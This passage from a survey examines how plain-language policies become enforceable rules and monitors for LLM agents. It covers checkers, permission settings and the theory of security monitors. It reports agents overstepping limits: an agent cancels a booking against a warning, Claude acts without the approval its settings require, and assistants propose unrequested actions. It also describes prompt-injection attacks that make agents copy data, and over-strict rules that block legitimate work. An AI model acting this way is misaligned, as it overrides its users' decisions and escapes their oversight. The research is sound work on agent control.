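The last condition is the opposite of Reddy and colleagues' choice. If a fact is missing or a check crashes, LeanGuard refuses the call.

The researchers proved that the program's decisions always match the mathematical meaning of the rules, but the proof does not cover whether the rules match the manuals. Two of the 45 rules, one in retail and one in telecom, are stricter than the manuals. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because of these two rules, so roughly one refusal in ten enforced a restriction that was not in the manuals.

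In LeanGuard, the software shows the customer the exact change on a separate confirmation screen and records the answer. The confirmation is valid only once and only for that change. Code can then check for the customer's consent by looking up the record, which the agent cannot create itself, as it could with the confirmation call in Agent-C's rules. The drawback is that the extra screen changes the customer's experience. In the tests, a language model stood in for the screen and sometimes recorded approvals wrongly. One recorded approval left out a limit that the customer had set on the payment.

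Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the five models.

| Field | Manual only | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Retail | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Telecom | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |

Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it they made none, which follows from the design. In the shop, results were worse with the rules than without them. The shop's tools already refuse many forbidden requests, so extra rules prevent little more and can still hinder the agents. The strict retail rule, which lets the agent modify each order only once, may have contributed. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern on a small set of retail tasks. Their checks lowered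 success from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a mistake in the code blocked corrected requests.

To look for breaches that the Lean rules do not cover, Sankar and colleagues had a language model compare each run with the original manual. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its hints. Some of the remaining flags were the language model's mistakes. Others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into code, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.

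Strict rules can also protect an agent by preventing it from doing its job. In a separate set of attack tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change anything. In the travel tasks, attacks in which the user gave malicious instructions succeeded 64% of the time without LeanGuard and never with it. But the agents' success rate on legitimate travel tasks also fell, from 67% to zero.

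### One manual, different rules

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports another translation of the airline manual, in which the agent's own model, Qwen3-235B, turned the text into 16 prohibitions in one step. The researchers then wrote 33 test cases by hand, and the rules gave the expected verdict in 32. The other case failed because the model had left out a ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate.

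The same study compared several ways of using the rules, with 100 runs of each.

| How the rules reached the agent | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown beside each record | 52% | 4 |
| A warning that the agent could override | 49% | 8 |
| A refusal | 54% | 0 |

The differences in task completion between the last three rows could be due to chance, but the differences in forbidden changes show the risk of a softer method. One agent received a warning that a booking did not qualify for cancellation, but the customer had mentioned a colleague's promise, and the agent replied, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". The refusals did not reliably help a different model, Qwen3.6-35B (73% without them and 75.5% with them). It seldom broke a rule that the code could check, and most of its wrong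 changes were permitted operations with wrong details.

The manual's wording leaves some questions open, even though a score of 32 out of 33 suggests that translating it into code is nearly solved. The researchers had found these questions by comparing the rules with the benchmark's reference solutions. For example, the manual forbids changing a trip's origin or destination, but it doesn't settle whether a customer who swaps LaGuardia for JFK, both in New York, has changed the destination. An early version of the rule treated the swap as a change, but the researchers altered it because the reference solutions allow the swap.

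They also dropped the manual's ban on cancelling a booking after one of its flights has flown, because the reference solutions contradict it. Reddy and colleagues, working from the same manual, kept the ban in their cancellation check. A researcher can settle the matter by following the reference solutions, but an airline has none, so someone who knows why the rule exists has to decide whether to enforce it.

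Comparing the rules with the reference solutions also reveals a loophole. A customer cannot change the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but can upgrade the cabin on any booking by paying the difference. So a customer can upgrade first and then change the flights, as the reference solution does in one task. When an agent tried these steps in the reverse order, the code blocked the flight change. By the same reasoning, a customer whose ticket does not qualify for cancellation could upgrade it to business class and then cancel it. Nothing in Kang and colleagues' list of 43 requirements prevents this. The airline may welcome the upgrade sale or consider this abuse, and even a careful translation of the text cannot establish which.

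Policies can be unclear even when people write them for machines to check. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for auditing stored runs of airline and retail agents. Of the policies that depend on a combination of facts, they kept two and excluded two for ambiguous wording.

### Facts that the agent cannot see

The cancellation check works because the airline's database records when the customer booked and in which class. It does not record whether a customer claiming on insurance is telling the truth about why they are cancelling, so code cannot check that part of the rule from the database alone.

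In an office, somebody in the organisation often knows the facts that the agent lacks. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of an employee who asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The agent shares all three files: a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The third is a planning document with guidance on pay that the personnel department had put there temporarily, and only that department and managers may see it. Nothing the agent can see, including the file's name, indicates this.

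Wu and Gong built 60 cases like this one and 60 similar cases in which the action was harmless. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases and made mistakes in 2 to 8 of the harmless ones. A better prompt would not have helped much, because the model cannot apply "share pay data only with managers" to a file it has no reason to connect with pay.

A checker that had the missing facts classified 93% of cases correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that checked only the content of messages. It held a map of the organisation's people, documents and access rules. Before each action, it computed how the map would change and tested the result against seven rules. One rule was that restricted information must not reach anyone outside its permitted audience. Wu and Gong designed the cases and the checker together and supplied a complete and correct map.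 Few organisations have such a map, and keeping one up to date would take continual work by people who know what each document is for.

### Tracing a translation back to the manual

An airline manager who receives 14 rules in Lean cannot tell by reading them whether they match the manual. Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on any translation. The coverage check catches forgotten bans by testing whether every requirement in the manual has at least one formal rule. The faithfulness check catches invented bans by testing whether every formal rule has a basis in the manual.

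Kang and colleagues checked whether each of the 43 requirements appeared in the checklist that GPT 5.4 had generated for PolicyGuard, then whether each of the 48 checklist items appeared in the manual.

| Direction | Result |
|---|---|
| From manual to checklist | 34 requirements exact, 8 partly covered, 1 missing |
| From checklist to manual | 43 items supported, 3 partly too strict, 2 without any basis |

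The missing requirement was that a customer cannot change cabin after one of the flights has flown. One of the two invented items turned a remark about how long refunds take into a duty to tell the customer before acting. The audit also found that the checklist allowed gold members in business class three free bags, while the manual allows four. That allowance comes from the same small table as Reddy and colleagues' baggage check, where it had probably looked too simple to get wrong.

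These errors remained even though a second language model had reviewed the checklist and corrected some of it before the audit. The researchers did the tracing, but an airline supervisor could do it just as well, because both documents are in plain English and each comparison involves only a sentence or two.

For rules in code, somebody first has to translate the code back into English, preferably somebody who has not seen the manual, since a person who has may write down what the rule ought to mean rather than what the code does. A literal translation of one of FORGE's cancellation rules might read, "Refuse to cancel a booking if the customer's reason is of a certain kind, the agent has looked up the booking, and the booking does not qualify." A manager would probably ask what happens if the agent has not looked up the booking. This rule would then allow the cancellation, so the airline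 needs another rule that requires the lookup. The manager would also ask which reasons count. A predicate defines them, and somebody has to translate that definition as well.

An airline could also test a draft rule on last month's conversations by looking at the ones it would have blocked. Nagarajan and colleagues studied a way to check stored runs against new policies written in plain language. One model writes a factual account of each run without knowing the policy, and another later judges from that account alone whether the run broke the policy. For eight policies, this took about a fifth of the text processing that rereading every run would have taken. On policies that combine several facts, the method gave a run that broke the policy a higher suspicion score than one that followed it about 78% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model reread the full run. This is accurate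 enough to pick out cases for a person to review, but not to replace the person.

### Principles that clash within one document

Some conflicts are easier to find in code than in prose because a solver can search for them, as with the care robots' rules. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, one of the longest public policies for language models.

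They decided against translating it into logic because the text relies on distinctions between "must", "should" and "may", and on defaults and exceptions, which formal languages tend to flatten. Their system, VeriSpec, keeps the text in English but splits it into 405 rules, each with a condition P under which it applies and a behaviour Q that it requires. Two rules i and j with the same priority are inconsistent if there is a situation s such that

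$$P_i(s) \,\land\, P_j(s) \,\land\, \text{no behaviour satisfies both } Q_i(s) \text{ and } Q_j(s)$$

Checking every pair of rules for conflicts would take more than 80,000 comparisons, so VeriSpec groups the rules by topic into 32 sets. A language model then examines each set. It may report a conflict only if it can describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that no example or exception elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict.

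VeriSpec reported 13 inconsistencies in the August 2026 version. Two reviewers examined each one and confirmed five. Without the burden of proof, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same sets, and the reviewers confirmed three. When the model received the whole document at once and was simply asked to find conflicts, it reported 16, all of them wrong.

In one confirmed case, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and wants only the translation, because another program will read the output. One rule is to follow such instructions without comment, and another is to point out false premises. In a second case, a user asks the model to add comments to a program that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule is to leave everything else as it was, and another is that code should run.

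The fifth case is less convincing. A user describes putting their child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." Under one passage the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and under another it should not flatter people. Because "may" gives permission without imposing a duty, an assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, so this is not an inconsistency by Xie and colleagues' own definition. The example depends on the meaning of "may", one of the words they had hoped to preserve by staying in English.

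OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed. It checks only for conflicts between two rules, so it would miss conflicts among three rules, like the one LEGOS-SLEEC can find in care-robot rules.

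## What people do when they set an agent's permissions themselves

An airline can pay someone to turn its manual into rules, but a person whose assistant reads their email and spends their money usually has only a settings page, and their choices there are the policy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well such settings protect people with no software background.

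### A scripted day with 18 actions

Yan recruited U.S. residents online, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed the choices of 113 people. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of what the user had asked for, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

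People in one group approved or denied every action themselves. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions automatically, let 8 run and passed the other 10 to the person. Those 10 included all 7 overreaching actions, so the model never decided on an overreaching action by itself.

The third group set standing rules before the day began. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, didn't fall into any category and ran automatically.

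| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

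Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but setting the rules took time. The overall saving was about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, because people set the rules only once. The three groups felt about equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown an operator which design protected people least.

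### Rules that settle a decision and rules that defer it

The 35 people with standing rules set 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

Choosing "ask" instead of "never" leaves the user to decide later, when they are busy and the agent has a specific, plausible request. In this experiment, 148 overreaching actions ran under standing rules. The user had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under "do it automatically".

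A short formula separates the two effects. Let n be the share of overreaching actions that a "never" rule covers, q the share that an "ask" rule covers, and r the share of those requests that people approve. The share blocked is

$$b = n + q\,(1 - r)$$

Here n = 31/245, q = 199/245 and r = 133/199, which gives a blocked share of 39.6%. If people had approved requests at the 40.3% rate of the group that decided on each request individually, the same rules would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than that group did. The share was therefore lower because people who had set rules approved more often when the assistant asked, which they did for each of the seven actions.

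Part of that difference comes from who saw the prompts, because a person who chose "never" for private information was not asked about reading private messages. But this cannot explain why standing rules blocked less overall, since that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have just set rules assume that any request that reaches them has already passed some check. Nobody has tested this, and Yan's data cannot show the reason.

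Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule in every category would have blocked all 7 overreaching actions, but also 6 of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport. Private information was the exception. Both scripted actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything required. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They did not know what would happen that day, and someone might reasonably want an assistant to read their messages on another occasion.

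Some people also changed their minds. Before the day began, everyone had answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a person had said "never" to a kind of overreach but later set an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved the request in 24 of those cases.

### How far the experiment reaches

Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the user likes it. Among people who approved each action individually, 88% allowed the call to the airport, probably because they thought it was a good idea. People who approved the lounge pass may also have welcomed the suggestion. The experiment therefore measures how often agents get permission to do more than people asked, not how often they cause harm. It also involved no real money or messages, and people may be more careful with their own.

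Yan also compared whole designs, which differed in when people decided, how many prompts they saw and how broad each decision was, so the result does not show that writing one's own rules makes a person less careful. Nor does it show that standing rules are bad in general, because these four categories were very coarse and did not let people write rules like "spend up to $40, but only on things I asked for".

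Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, so they were not randomly assigned. Excluding them makes the gaps somewhat larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) but leaves only 16 people with standing rules.

The participants were also making decisions about their own affairs. A hospital safety officer who chooses "ask" leaves the decision to someone else, perhaps a night-shift nurse who does not know why the rule exists. The experiment does not cover that case, but its results give the officer a reason to find out how often staff would say yes.

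### What an "ask" rule depends on

Asking the user is also one of AgentSpec's four responses, and it protects people only as well as they judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the request alone does not contain enough information to judge it. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

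Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 such requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. With a prompt that repeated the user's restriction and explained what the file contained, they approved 24.2%. A plain log of the same facts reduced approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The difference between the log and the explanatory prompt could be due to chance. The explanatory prompt also raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%.

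Even a good prompt let about a quarter of the forbidden requests through. In a separate test with no people involved, the software behind the prompt blocked violations, and the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The two tests used different cases, so the rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a restriction software can check should not depend on someone reading a prompt carefully.

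People who work with agents every day also lose patience with permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

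An agent may act without asking even when the user has set it to ask. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the Claude chatbot sometimes ran an action set to "Needs approval" without asking. In one case it created an email draft, explaining that the user's request had implied permission. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no setting that guaranteed they would be asked every time.

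### When the most restrictive rule wins

One action can fall under several rules. Sending a bank statement to an accountant, for example, both accesses private information and sends it to someone. The care-robot teams resolved such conflicts by discussing them, but an assistant needs an answer at once. Yan built working software to show how the categories could control real tools, and it always applies the most restrictive rule that matches. If the settings are ordered allow < ask < never, and dᵢ is the setting of rule i, then

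$$\text{decision} = \max\{\, d_i : \text{rule } i \text{ matches the action} \,\}$$

The order of the rules does not matter, and no other rule can cancel a ban, as with blocking in a scenario-based program. The experiment did not test this, because each of the 18 actions fell into at most one category.

The drawback is that nobody can write an exception to a ban. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that applies the same order, gives the example of a ban on all commands for Amazon's cloud service. The ban also blocks a command that only lists stored files, even if another rule allows it. To allow that command, the user has to replace the broad ban with narrower ones, and may forget something the broad ban covered.

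Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the assistant could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient and keep asking about others. The new rule would have no effect under Yan's own order of precedence, because the general "ask" rule would still match every message and override it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so the assistant might base a permanent permission on approvals the user gave inattentively.

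The alternative is to give the more specific rule precedence. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) compared this with the Microsoft Windows method, in which a ban on a group overrides a permission for one of its members. The researchers gave technical students, none of whom had worked as a system administrator, a simulated file server and asked them to change who could open which files. Two groups of 18 used the same display but different precedence rules.

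| Task | Ban on the group wins | More specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| Give Jana access that her group lacks | 11% correct | 89% correct |
| Make a group's ban apply to Kent, who has his own permission | 88% correct | 50% correct |

Under the Windows method, students could give Jana access only by removing her from the group or changing the rule for everyone in it. Under the other method, where more specific rules take precedence, they could add a rule for Jana, but half of the students using it failed Kent's task, in which his old personal permission could stay in effect despite the new ban. Reeder and colleagues consider the second method better overall, and students using it were more accurate across the six tasks (70% against 42%). The choice is harder for prohibitions, because Kent has no reason to report that he can still open the files.

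*More than skin deep* (Reeder et al., 2011) concludes that a better display cannot fully correct for a poor precedence rule. A domain expert who writes permissions therefore needs to know which rule takes precedence when two conflict, even if every setting is written in plain English.

### Sorting tools into the categories

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand, so each "never" rule worked perfectly. A real assistant would connect to tools from many companies and have to categorise their actions itself.

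Yan tested how well a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labels tools by what they can do. Three people labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model listed exactly the same actions as the people for 69% of the tools, and the same main action for 90%. Missing labels matter because a tool that mainly edits files but can also delete them would escape a ban on deletion if the model listed only editing.

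Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the share of missed tools only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, its action labels for five of them varied between runs.

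The test deliberately included many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower, but Yan did not test tools with descriptions written to mislead. The model also sorts each tool only once, from its description, and cannot separate harmless uses of it from dangerous ones. Yan concludes that this sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

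### Hard and soft constraints

Yan's participants could choose how strict a rule was but not its content. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people choose both. The system drafts plans, such as a holiday itinerary, from a request in plain English. Users add constraints in their own words and mark each one as hard (a requirement) or soft (a preference). In an earlier version, users set strictness with a numerical slider, but they did not know which number to choose.

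A language model translates each hard constraint into temporal logic, and the system translates the formula back into English so the user can accept or delete it. Another model drafts three plans and converts them into a form that a verification program can check against the formulas. For soft constraints, a language model gives each plan one to five stars and explains its rating.

However, plans that violate a hard constraint still reach the user. The system shows the plans with the fewest violations first and lists the constraints each one breaks. This is reasonable for a draft that a person will read, but an agent that acts by itself would need stricter enforcement.

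Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83% for the formulas and 97% for the converted plans. These figures measure how closely the text matches the researchers' own translations, character by character, and not how many translations have the right meaning. One constraint was that the cook must get a snack while cooking. The correct formula and the model's version were:

$$F(\textit{cooking} \land \textit{snack}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F\,\textit{snack}$$

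A snack at bedtime satisfies the second formula. In 13 other instances, the model used the wrong name for an event, so the verification program may look for something that does not appear in the plan.

In the main study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They found the full version more useful and satisfying than the versions with no constraints or only hard constraints. They did not rate it reliably higher than the version with only soft constraints, though they needed fewer corrections with it. Lee and colleagues measured opinions and corrections, but not whether the finished plans met the constraints. Six people were particularly frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation, because they had expected it to be reliable.

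### Six experts and their own rules

Lee and colleagues then invited six professionals to plan a task from their own work. Two managed university programmes, and the others were an academic adviser, a grant accountant, an interior designer and a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience. The six wrote their own rules, which is rare in this field.

The experts relied mostly on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Some of their rules, such as "paint the walls before installing the toilet", suited temporal logic very well. Many others did not, because a budget of $3,500 requires arithmetic, "at least one faculty speaker" requires counting, and "permits take one month" requires a calendar. The system failed to verify these more often than the rules that suited temporal logic, and the experts rated its performance lower.

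All six also found it hard to list their rules because they had followed them for so long that they no longer thought about them. Some assumed that the system knew what any colleague would know, but it interpreted "one year" as twelve months when the expert meant a nine-month academic year. Five of the six suggested templates for recurring rules.

Six people are enough to show that a problem exists, but not how common it is or what other problems there are. If one expert in five would make a certain dangerous mistake, the chance that none of six randomly chosen experts makes it is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. These six were recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts, so they were not a random sample. They also tried only the full version of the system.

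U-Define has no "ask" setting, and an expert whose hard constraint was too strict lost only a few minutes, because the system just put a warning beside a draft. The study is therefore weak evidence that professionals commit to firm rules more readily than the people in Yan's experiment, who mostly chose "ask".

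## One medication rule written in all four languages

The cases so far differ in field as well as language, which makes the languages hard to compare, so this section uses one invented example for all four. Suppose a hospital agent can order doses of one painkiller for one patient. Under the spacing rule, it must not give a second dose within six hours unless a physician has approved it. Under the pain rule, it must treat severe pain with a dose within 30 minutes. No clinician has checked either rule, and a real ward would have other painkillers available.

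### Four versions of the spacing rule

As a scenario, the spacing rule takes three lines:

```
repeat forever:
    wait for DOSE
    wait for APPROVAL or SIX_HOURS_UP, while blocking DOSE
```

The scenario keeps track of the last dose but cannot measure time. Another program has to run a six-hour timer, restart it at every dose, and request the event SIX_HOURS_UP when it goes off. If that program fails to restart the timer, nobody could find the mistake by reading the scenario. Suppose the patient gets a dose at 08:00 and another, with a physician's approval, at 09:00. If the timer from 08:00 is still running, it goes off at 14:00 and the block is lifted an hour early.

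The formula is easier to write with operators that look back in time. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), use three that are useful here:

- O with the window [a, b] ("once") is true if the statement after it held at some point between a and b time units ago.
- p S q ("since") is true if q held at some point, now or earlier, and p has held at every point after that.
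- Y p ("previously") is true if p held at the point just before this one.

With time in minutes, the spacing rule becomes:

$$G\,\bigl(\textit{dose} \rightarrow \neg O_{[1,359]}\,\textit{dose} \;\lor\; Y(\neg\textit{dose} \;S\; \textit{approval})\bigr)$$

In words, whenever the agent gives a dose, either there was no dose in the previous 359 minutes, or a physician has given an approval that no earlier dose has used up. The Y is easy to forget, but without it "no dose since the approval" would have to be true at the moment of the new dose, so an earlier approval would never permit that dose.

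The window also lets an agent order two doses in the same minute. It starts at 1 because a window starting at 0 would include the new dose itself and forbid every dose. But two separate doses with the same timestamp are zero minutes apart, so they fall outside the window. Numbering the doses would fix this, because the formula could then refer to "a different dose".

The formula also needs a clock that the agent cannot alter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of monitors for tool-using agents, explicitly requires a trusted clock to enforce any rule with a time window.

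In AgentSpec's trigger-check-enforce form, the rule is:

```
rule @dose_spacing
trigger GiveDose
check dose_in_last_six_hours
      !approval_since_last_dose
enforce stop
end
```

Here any check on past events has to be written into the predicates, which Wang and colleagues give the user's instruction and the agent's run so far. If a nurse gave the 08:00 dose, or the agent gave it in an earlier run, a predicate that searches only the current run will miss it and let the agent order another. The programmer has to make the predicate check the patient's record, and a reader can't tell from the predicate's name whether it does.

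In plain English, the rule is "Do not give a second dose of the drug within six hours unless a physician has approved it." This version needs no timer or predicate, but the reader has to decide what "approved it" covers. All three formal versions require a new approval after the last dose, and each approval covers one dose. The English sentence could also be read to allow standing approval, since a physician who prescribed the drug "every four hours as needed" has arguably approved every later dose in advance. A nurse may know which reading the hospital intends. Somebody has to settle the question before writing a formal version, whereas an operator can paste the sentence into a prompt without noticing the ambiguity.

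### Severe pain two hours after a dose

The patient gets a dose at 08:00 and is in severe pain at 10:00. No physician is reachable.

```
                    08:00     10:00  10:30               14:00
                    dose      pain
spacing: no dose    |=====================================|
pain: dose needed             |======|
```

If the pain starts a minutes after the last dose, every moment at which a dose would satisfy the pain rule falls inside the ban whenever

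$$a + 30 < 360, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad a < 330$$

Without a physician, severe pain in the first five and a half hours after a dose therefore always produces a conflict.

**Scenarios stall.** A scenario for the pain rule would wait for SEVERE_PAIN and then request DOSE until it happens. From 10:00 one scenario requests the dose and another blocks it, and in Corsi and colleagues' method the block overrides the request. If nothing else is happening, the program waits without an error message. At 14:00 the timer lifts the block, and the program gives the dose at once because the request is still active, even if the pain stopped at 11:00. The priorities that Berzack and Katz added for their board game would avoid the stall, but only if someone had decided in advance which rule matters more.

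**Temporal logic can report the conflict, if someone asks the right question.** The pain rule is:

$$G\,(\textit{pain} \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}\,\textit{dose})$$

A search for one run that obeys both formulas misses the conflict, as it did with the stolen card, because a day without pain satisfies both. A solver finds the conflict if someone specifies the situation at 10:00 and that no approval will arrive by 10:30. The solver that Feng and colleagues built for care-robot rules searches for such situations automatically.

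The backward calculation behind a shield shows that no shield exists for this pair of rules. A patient may be in pain, the agent must then give a dose, and the pain may return an hour later with no physician available. Even before the first dose, the agent therefore cannot guarantee that it will obey both rules. The hospital would learn this before the agent treated anyone. By contrast, a monitor that judges one call at a time would allow the 08:00 dose. Dantas and colleagues note that AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard give guarantees only over one step or a short horizon.

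**AgentSpec stops the action.** When the agent proposes a dose at 10:00, both conditions in the check are true, so AgentSpec ends the run. The patient is still in pain, and the agent can no longer call for help. AgentSpec could ask the user for approval instead of stopping, but it would accept a "yes" from anyone at the screen, physician or not.

The hospital could also write the pain rule in AgentSpec, using "give a dose" as the set action. But under Wang and colleagues' formal definition, the system adds a set action to the run without testing it against the other rules, so the agent could give the dose at 10:00 and break the spacing rule. In the paper's informal description, the system re-evaluates the rules after each action, but by then the agent would already have given the dose.

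**A language model that reads both sentences might withhold the dose or give it.** It might also page another physician, as a good nurse would. None of the formal versions provides for that, and this possibility is the best argument for plain language here. But nobody can predict what the model will do, and it may do something different next time. If the ordering tool accepts any dose, a wrong choice produces no error, as with the silent failures that Reddy and colleagues found at the simulated airline.

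All four languages could express an instruction to page the duty nurse whenever the agent cannot lawfully treat severe pain, but someone has to think of that instruction first.

### Why halting an agent cannot enforce the pain rule

A monitor can enforce the spacing rule by stopping the agent, but stopping it does not help a patient in pain. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the general limit of monitors that watch a program's steps and can only halt the program before a forbidden one.

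Such a monitor checks a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it, even if later steps might have made it acceptable, because the program might end there. The monitor must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

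Halting never breaks a rule that such a monitor can enforce, and several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules. Pure prohibitions therefore cannot conflict as long as the agent is always free to do nothing. The floor robot lacked that freedom because it could not stand still. The hospital agent is free to do nothing, and it faces a conflict only because the pain rule is a duty.

The pain rule is nevertheless a safety property, because it has a deadline. But Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the program. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because the seconds keep passing after the program halts. If the limit counted the program's steps instead, halting would enforce it. In the same way, a monitor could enforce "treat severe pain within 30 of the agent's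 steps" by freezing the agent at step 29, but the patient would never get a dose.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact condition. They separate events that the monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. With σᵢ again standing for the first i events of a run, and β for any continuation in which time keeps passing, their version of a safety property P is:

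$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\; \sigma_i \text{ does not end in an observe-only event} \;\land\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

The only addition to the 1985 definition is the condition on how σᵢ ends. A breach of the spacing rule always ends in a dose, which a monitor can block, but a breach of the pain rule ends in a clock tick just after 10:30. Until that tick, a dose could still have satisfied the rule, so the monitor could not have detected a breach any earlier.

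Basin and colleagues give examples of the same two kinds of rule. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, but not a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, rather than only halt the program. Suppose the hospital requires a written reason for every order, but the agent may file it after ordering. A monitor that can only halt would have to reject the order immediately, because the run might end before the agent files a reason. A monitor that can suppress actions holds the order back, lets the agent continue as if the order had gone through, and releases it once the reason is on file.

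Ligatti and colleagues proved that such monitors can enforce any "renewal" property, given that a program can decide whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. A property P is a renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

$$\sigma \in P \iff \sigma_i \in P \text{ for infinitely many } i$$

Under a renewal property, a valid run may pass through invalid stages, such as an order that has no reason yet, as long as it keeps returning to a valid stage. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties.

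The method has limits that matter in a hospital. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. In the same way, it could not pretend to give a dose and then wait to see whether the pain eased. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have, so it could not supply a physician's signed approval.

Ray applies this theory to agents whose tool calls have irreversible effects, using the example of a rule that the agent must eventually confirm every payment. A monitor that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived would enforce this rule, but a gate that must decide before each call and cannot undo a payment would not. Ray proves that gates of this kind enforce only safety properties, even if they can replace one call with another.

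Hublet and colleagues built an enforcer, WhyEnf, that can insert the action the pain rule requires. It can intervene just before each clock tick, so it could order the dose itself at 10:30. Designers usually want an enforcer to be transparent, meaning that it never alters a run that would have obeyed the rules anyway. At 10:05 the agent might still give the dose unprompted, so a transparent enforcer has to hold off, and the patient may wait until 10:30 for the dose.

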